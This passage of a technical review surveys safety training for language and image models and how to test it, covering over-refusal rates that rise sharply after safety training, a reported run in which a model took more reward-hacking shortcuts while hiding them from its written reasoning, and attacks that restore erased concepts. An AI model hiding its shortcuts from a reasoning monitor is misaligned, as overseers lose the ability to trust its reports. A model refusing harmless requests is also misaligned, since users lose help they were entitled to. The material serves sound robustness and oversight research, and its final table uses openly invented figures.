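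Late positions can also change under an ordinary preference loss. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version of DPO that trains in stages. This staged version suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe responses by an average of 9.0 per token, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The fading is therefore a tendency of these losses, and it depends on how the trainer presents the data.

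### A change that lasts through the response

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which puts many more tokens between the prompt and the answer. The thinking can contain harmful detail even when the answer is a refusal. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to make all of this text safe.

Their method starts with supervised fine-tuning on 100 prompts, which teaches the model to assess the request, name any harmful intent, refuse and offer a safe alternative. It then uses GRPO with four rewards from a grading model, which scores whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer is useful.

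The benchmark in the next table scores the reasoning and the answer separately. The baseline is GRPO with a single reward for a safe response.

| Model size | Training | Reasoning score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 11.0 | 51.0 |
| 1.5B | GRPO, one reward | 26.6 | 93.0 |
| 1.5B | SAVeR² | 30.6 | 95.8 |
| 7B | None | 24.6 | 71.8 |
| 7B | GRPO, one reward | 27.3 | 98.8 |
| 7B | SAVeR² | 77.9 | 98.9 |
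| 14B | None | 38.4 | 85.1 |
| 14B | GRPO, one reward | 40.9 | 99.9 |
| 14B | SAVeR² | 76.3 | 99.8 |

At 7B and 14B, a single reward made the answers safe but left the reasoning almost unchanged. Both methods send a gradient to the reasoning tokens, but making the reasoning safe also required a reward that depended on what those tokens contained. The methods also differed in their warm-up and choice of training data, but when Sun and colleagues removed only the reward for safety reasoning, the 7B model's combined score fell from 78 to 52.

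They also measured the KL divergence at each token and found that it stayed high throughout responses to harmful prompts and low on general tasks. This is the opposite of the shallow pattern, but it is weaker evidence of deep safety than it looks, because the description of the SAVeR² measurement doesn't specify what kind of response was used. Qi and colleagues measured both models on harmful answers, so a high value meant that the aligned model was less likely to continue the harmful text. If the SAVeR² responses were safe, the divergence could come largely from the new format, which changes the wording from beginning to end.

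The training increased refusals of harmless requests. In three tests of over-refusal, the original 7B model refused 5% of requests, and the trained model refused 48%. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training, the trained model refused 22%.

### Making an early change work

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. They argue that if the opening of a response largely determines the rest, a trainer should put the safety decision there and train it well. Their model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then a reply. The main reward is a rule that checks the decision against the conversation's known label, so training needs no judge. A second version uses a judge to score the reply and also allows a safe redirection.

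The target is harm spread over several turns of a conversation, where each message looks innocent. The table gives the average share of safe responses on five benchmarks for this kind of harm, and the share of harmless prompts refused on two others, XSTest and XSB. X-Boundary and MUSE-D are the strongest competing methods on the two models.

| Model | Training | Safe (%) | XSTest refused (%) | XSB refused (%) |
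|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | X-Boundary | 86.3 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rule reward | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Judge reward | 92.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | MUSE-D | 85.7 | 20.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Rule reward | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Judge reward | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

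Refusing more than half of the harmless prompts on XSB would be a serious problem in a product, although Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. The competing methods that reach high safety have much the same problem.

In one experiment, they deliberately truncated the gradient by masking every token after the decision, so the reply contributed nothing to it. The model became somewhat more robust than with the full gradient, refused harmless prompts moderately more often, and answered as well as before. Leaving out most of the response did not reduce safety because the reply depends on the decision. Even before training, replacing the decision with a refusal led to a safe reply every time. When they removed the decision line and kept the assessment, safety fell on every benchmark, and against human-written attacks the model was less safe than the untrained one.

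The KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. By Qi and colleagues' measure, the reply itself is still shallowly aligned. Ma and colleagues' own intervention suggests that their design moves the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates, although they say it removes it. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, although training made the reply harder to turn unsafe. The design is therefore best suited to systems in which users can't edit the model's output. The attacks tested followed fixed scripts and didn't adapt to the new defence.

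### When training pressure reaches the reasoning

Letting the reward depend on more of the text can also make a model harder to supervise. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google measured how often the model used reward hacks and how often its reasoning mentioned them.

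During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. The model still took shortcuts, and solution features associated with them became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement while the behaviour got worse.

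In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The policy gradient includes the reasoning tokens in both runs because they are part of the response. The runs differed in whether the wording of the reasoning could affect the reward.

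SAVeR² deliberately makes the wording of the reasoning affect the reward. It rewards the model for writing a safety assessment, whereas the pressure in Google's run led the model to write less about its shortcuts, so the outcome may differ. But SAVeR²'s largest gains are in the score for written reasoning, and a model could achieve those by learning what a grader scores highly. Ruling this out would require checking whether the stated assessment still predicts the model's behavior on tasks where no grader has ever scored its reasoning.

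## Testing whether the change is robust

The training judge's score can improve while the unsafe behaviour persists, so the trainer should test the finished model in ways that training didn't optimise for. The trainer should choose the checkpoint and the test prompts before running any tests, because picking the checkpoint with the best attack results would optimise the model for those tests. The trainer should also run every test on the original model to measure how much training changed the failure rate.

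| Test | Sign of a superficial change | Gradient that might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A judge not used in training | Only the training judge's score improves | Any gradient through the judge, especially one that trains only late steps |
| Unseen and adversarial prompts | New wording brings the content back | A late-step gradient that leaves early composition unsafe |
| Another sampler, step count or guidance strength | Added noise or weaker guidance brings the content back | A full-trajectory gradient, which is exact for only one sampler |
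| Harmless fine-tuning | Training on unrelated pictures brings the content back | A late-step gradient whose small correction is easy to overwrite |
| Ordinary prompts | Wrong objects, near-copies or evasive pictures | An exploding full-chain gradient, or any gradient that trains for too long |

The last column is conjecture. It follows from the mechanisms in earlier sections, not from experiments that changed only the gradient.

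### A judge not used in training

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack on a classifier, in which a tiny change to an image produces a large change in the score. They measure how exposed a reward $r$ is to this with its sharpness,

$$S=\mathbb E\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big],$$

the average drop in reward after the worst change of size $\rho$. One step against the reward gradient gives a good enough estimate of that worst change.

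Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2 with a truncated gradient, and sharpness was tracked throughout. When sharpness was higher, scores from two other preference models were lower, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Sharpness and image quality can both drift as training continues, so the correlations don't prove that one causes the other.

Their remedy computes the reward after slightly worsening both the image and the model's parameters. This largely removes from the gradient any gain that depends on one fragile pixel pattern. In a test on one prompt set, using preference rewards rather than safety rewards, ordinary AlignProp raised the HPSv2.1 score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With the remedy, the scores reached 32.02 and 21.53. HPSv2.1 was the training score, and it rose by seven more points with the remedy, so the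 remedy improved the optimisation as well as limiting the hacking.

A safety trainer could apply the same measure to a nudity classifier by counting how many "safe" verdicts flip after a change to the image that is too small to see. Many flips would suggest that the model has learned to exploit the classifier. Checking the images with a second classifier also helps, but the U-Net trained for gender balance passed that kind of check, so people should look at a sample of the images as well.

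### Unseen and adversarial prompts

Published attacks test different things. Ready-made collections such as Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion measure how well existing attacks transfer to a new model. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D test whether a limited search against the finished model can find a prompt that works. Textual inversion learns a new word vector from pictures of the concept, to test whether the model can still draw the concept when given an almost ideal input.

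In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran several of these tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasing ten kinds of object and three art styles, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on unrelated concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Unrelated concepts |
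|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD, whole U-Net | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

UCE and RECE calculate new weights directly, without gradient training. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts during training. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at denoising pictures of the concept.

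All six methods look successful on ordinary prompts. RECE also resists UnlearnDiffAtk fairly well, but textual inversion, which learns a new word vector for the concept, brings the concept back in 58% of images. Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, which steers the prompt elsewhere and leaves the knowledge in place, from removal, which makes the concept unlikely. By that distinction, UCE, RECE and ESD mostly achieve avoidance. The evidence for removal is less clear because the three methods that resist textual inversion also draw unrelated concepts much worse, so some of their robustness may come from general damage to the model.

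Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) report very low attack success rates with little damage for TRuST, the method they propose in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*. At every update, TRuST finds the parameters that most affect the CLIP match between a generated image and the unwanted concept, and trains only those. These parameters are in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. Earlier methods chose such parameters once, before training, but Mansi and colleagues found that the relevant set changes at every step.

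One version of TRuST penalises the number of parameters selected. The published formula computes this number by counting values above a threshold, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The formula alone therefore doesn't show how the penalty trains the model. A second version penalises how sensitive the noise prediction is to the selected parameters. Both losses act on single sampling steps.

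The counting version cut attack success on nudity from 83.5% to 0.8% with Ring-A-Bell, from 96.8% to 6.2% with MMA-Diffusion and from 79.7% to 1.2% with UnlearnDiffAtk. But in another test in the same paper, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4.9% of the time against this version. Results vary even more between papers. Mansi and colleagues measured a 27.3% success rate for MMA-Diffusion against AdvUnlearn, while Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured 0.3% in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The two papers used different versions of Stable Diffusion. Anyone comparing two training methods therefore has to attack both models themselves, with the same detector and search budget.

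### Another sampler, step count and guidance strength

Whether a concept stays erased can depend on the sampler. Lu and colleagues report that erased concepts almost never appeared with the usual deterministic sampler. With an ordinary stochastic sampler, the classifier detected them in 13% of images from ESD, 20% from a version of ESD that trains only cross-attention, and 17% from UCE. With their own probe, which adds even more noise, the rates were 22% to 31%, but the probe keeps the best of several images, so those rates overstate the risk for a single image.

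Gradient methods that train through one fixed sampler might have the same problem, since DRaFT's preference score was lower when noise was added. Varying the step count during training, as Shen and colleagues did, may help.

In another test by Lu and colleagues, the original model ran the first five of 50 steps and the erased model ran the rest. The erased concept still appeared in 33% of images with ESD and 43% with UCE, but only 3% with STEREO. When the original model ran the first ten steps, STEREO's rate rose to 21%.

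The reverse split, in which the retrained model runs only the early steps, is the adapter test proposed earlier for truncated gradients. A model trained through only the last few steps might pass Lu and colleagues' test but fail the reverse, though that is a conjecture.

Guidance strength matters because most image models exaggerate the effect of the prompt. At each step the sampler uses

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+w\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big),$$

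where $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt and $w$ the guidance strength, often 7.5. In the earlier ESD example, the empty prompt gave 0.2 and training moved the prediction for "nudity" to −0.1. At $w=7.5$ the sampler therefore uses −2.05, and at $w=2$ it uses −0.4. The push away from nudity is almost four times as strong at the usual setting, so an evaluation at 7.5 alone could hide a weak erasure. Yousaf and colleagues gave every method 50 deterministic steps at 7.5, which is fair to the methods but covers only one setting.

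Numerical precision seems to matter less. When Mansi and colleagues ran the counting version of TRuST in two 16-bit formats, the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk attacks fell from 4.9% to 3.9% in one format and 4.4% in the other.

For language models, the trainer can vary the sampling temperature and supply the opening of an unsafe answer, as in the tests of shallow alignment.

### Harmless fine-tuning

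People who download an image model often train it further on their own pictures. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that this can bring back an erased concept even when the new pictures don't show it. They removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods, then fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. The share of images showing an erased celebrity rose from 14% to 95% with ESD and from 0% to 69% with EraseDiff.

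For unsafe content, the share rose from 55% to 84% for ESD and from 32% to 88% for EraseDiff. UCE's rate rose only from 65% to 67%, but UCE had removed little to begin with. It held up well on celebrities, at 0.1% before and 0.4% after. Even so, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, deliberately brought back objects erased by both ESD and UCE with light fine-tuning.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return with a linear denoiser that predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. Erasure has removed its output along some directions $C$, so $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ projects onto those directions. They give a lower bound on the fine-tuning gradient along $C$, based on how far the new training overlaps with $C$. In this simple model the gradient also has an exact value,

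$$-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P_C ,$$

which is never zero, whatever the new pictures show, because denoising training adds noise in every direction. But a change in these weights doesn't necessarily restore the concept. If the new pictures contain nothing along $C$, the best denoiser treats everything there as noise and removes it. The model therefore explains why fine-tuning disturbs an erasure better than it explains why the old face comes back.

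Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, used data even less related to the erased content. After erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, they trained each resulting model on four photos of a dog for 200 steps with DreamBooth, a common way to teach a model a new subject. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced nudity before and after this training.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
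|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44 → 50 | 76 → 91 |
| Co-Erasing | 2 → 30 | 12 → 77 |
| ResAlign | 12 → 14 | 38 → 38 |
| SHACE | 2 → 6 | 14 → 26 |

Co-Erasing, which learns from images as well as text, had the lowest adversarial rate before fine-tuning on the dog photos and one of the highest afterwards. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it trains. SHACE, which Li and colleagues propose, freezes the 30 attention heads (small units inside the attention layers) that changed least in trial fine-tuning runs, on the theory that an erasure stored there would be easy to undo.

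Their ablation supports freezing heads more than it supports the theory. With guns as the erased concept and no frozen heads, success on ordinary prompts rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning. With 30 heads frozen, it rose to only 6% when they were the most stable heads and 4% when they were random or the least stable. The choice of heads mainly affected success on adversarial prompts, which before fine-tuning was 10% with the most stable heads frozen, 34% with random ones and 28% with the least stable.

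All these versions use the same kind of loss as ESD, which trains one step at a time. The persistence of the change can therefore vary a great deal even when the gradient is backpropagated in the same way, so a comparison of full-trajectory and truncated gradients has to train the same parameters in every run.

Deliberate retraining on the erased content is a harder test. Mansi and colleagues retrained their model on 349 nude images for 30 steps, and success on I2P rose only from 0.27% to 0.38%. That is few steps compared with the 200 on dog photos, and they didn't report results on adversarial prompts after the retraining. Li and colleagues note that no existing method of this kind guarantees resistance to such relearning.

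### Quality, variety and over-refusal

A model that has stopped following prompts can look safe and still get good quality scores. Yousaf and colleagues show this with TIFA, a benchmark of about 25,000 questions on whether images contain the objects, numbers, colours and relations in their prompts. The table compares TIFA with the usual measures on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is the average over four attacks and the sexual prompts in I2P, and the GenEval score excludes the position and attribute-binding tests.

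| Method | Attack success (%) | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.6 | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| RECE | 18.1 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| DES | 1.0 | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| STEREO | 2.5 | 21.7 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4 | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| SAGE | 1.2 | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 |

DES, which retrains the text encoder, has a better FID than the untrained model but loses 4.7 points on TIFA and 13 on questions about food. FID compares whole collections of images, so it can miss a wrong colour or a missing object. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, is less misleading than the paper suggests. It ranks the eight existing methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie, though it makes the losses look small. The two detailed benchmarks sometimes rank methods differently. STEREO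 scores higher than AdvUnlearn on TIFA but lower on GenEval.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder. Safety training pulls the vectors for different prompts closer together and changes which prompts are neighbours. For DES, the question types with the largest contraction also had the largest TIFA losses. Their method, SAGE, adds two terms to DES that preserve the spread and the neighbourhoods, which recovers most of the loss. Training the text encoder instead of the U-Net, as advised earlier, therefore needs its own check for lost detail.

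An image model over-refuses when it responds to a harmless prompt related to the erased concept with an evasive or incomplete picture. Mansi and colleagues tested this by erasing Van Gogh's style and prompting for ordinary objects in that style. The erasure lowered their style score from 0.88 to 0.18, as intended, but it also lowered the object score from 0.93 to 0.82. The object score fell most for flowers and trees, perhaps because Van Gogh painted them so often. A similar test of a nudity eraser could use prompts for swimmers, medical drawings or classical sculpture.

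The harmless test prompts should cover subjects that training didn't protect. Mansi and colleagues protected 40 everyday concepts and also tested 40 others. CLIPScore barely dropped on either set, though TIFA would be a stricter measure. Variety within and across prompts should be checked separately, as described earlier.

### A matched comparison of gradients

A fair experiment would change only the gradient. Every run would start from the same image model and train the same adapter with the same classifier, prompts and reference penalty. The experiment could compare gradients through the last step, the last four steps, four detached steps spread over the chain, and the full chain with clipping. It could also include a policy gradient that uses the same classifier's score without its derivative.

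Each method should have its own learning rate, because a single rate for all of them can favour short gradients. Each should get the same number of trial runs to find that rate, using separate prompts and no attack results.

The models then need two comparisons:

- At equal reward, the trainer saves checkpoints often and takes the first one from each run that reaches a chosen score on validation prompts. Passaro and colleagues compared SERF with its rivals at nearly equal reward in this way. A method that never reaches the score has failed, and lowering the bar for it would spoil the comparison.
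- At equal compute, every method gets the same total budget. With the figures from earlier sections, 2,700 units pay for 100 updates through the last step, 73 with four detached steps or 27 through the full chain.

Comparing the methods at equal reward shows whether models with the same score can differ in robustness, and comparing them at equal compute shows which method uses that compute better. Both comparisons need several random seeds, with each seed fixing the same prompt order and starting noise for all the methods. Researchers should run all five tests on every resulting model.

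### A ranking that reverses

The numbers in this example are invented. A trainer compares a last-step gradient with a detached gradient, using five seeds for each and an adaptive attack on 142 prompts. The judge's score runs from 0 to 1, and higher means safer.

| Invented result, average of five seeds | Last step | Detached |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score at equal compute | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Attack success at equal compute | 45% | 26% |
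| Attack success at a judge's score of 0.93 | 42% | 26% |

In this invented case, training with the last-step gradient gives the better judge score, but attacks succeed clearly more often against the resulting model. Stopping that training early, when its judge score matches the other method's, barely reduces attack success. The model has learned to produce outputs that the judge scores well, but training has not removed much of the unsafe content.

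A rate from 142 prompts is uncertain. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of prompts, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 64 successes out of 142, or 45%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 53%. For 37 successes, or 26%, it runs from 20% to 34%. A model with no successes out of 142 could still have a true rate of up to 2.6%.

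These intervals cover only the choice of prompts for one trained model. Another training run could come out differently, as the invented counts for each seed show:

| Successful attacks out of 142 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 64 | 58 | 70 | 61 | 67 |
| Detached | 37 | 52 | 29 | 41 | 26 |

The average gap is 27 prompts, or 19 percentage points. A paired t-interval over the five seeds runs from 6 to 32 points. The detached gradient is therefore probably more robust here, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. On seed 2 alone, the gap was 6 prompts, too small to distinguish from chance.
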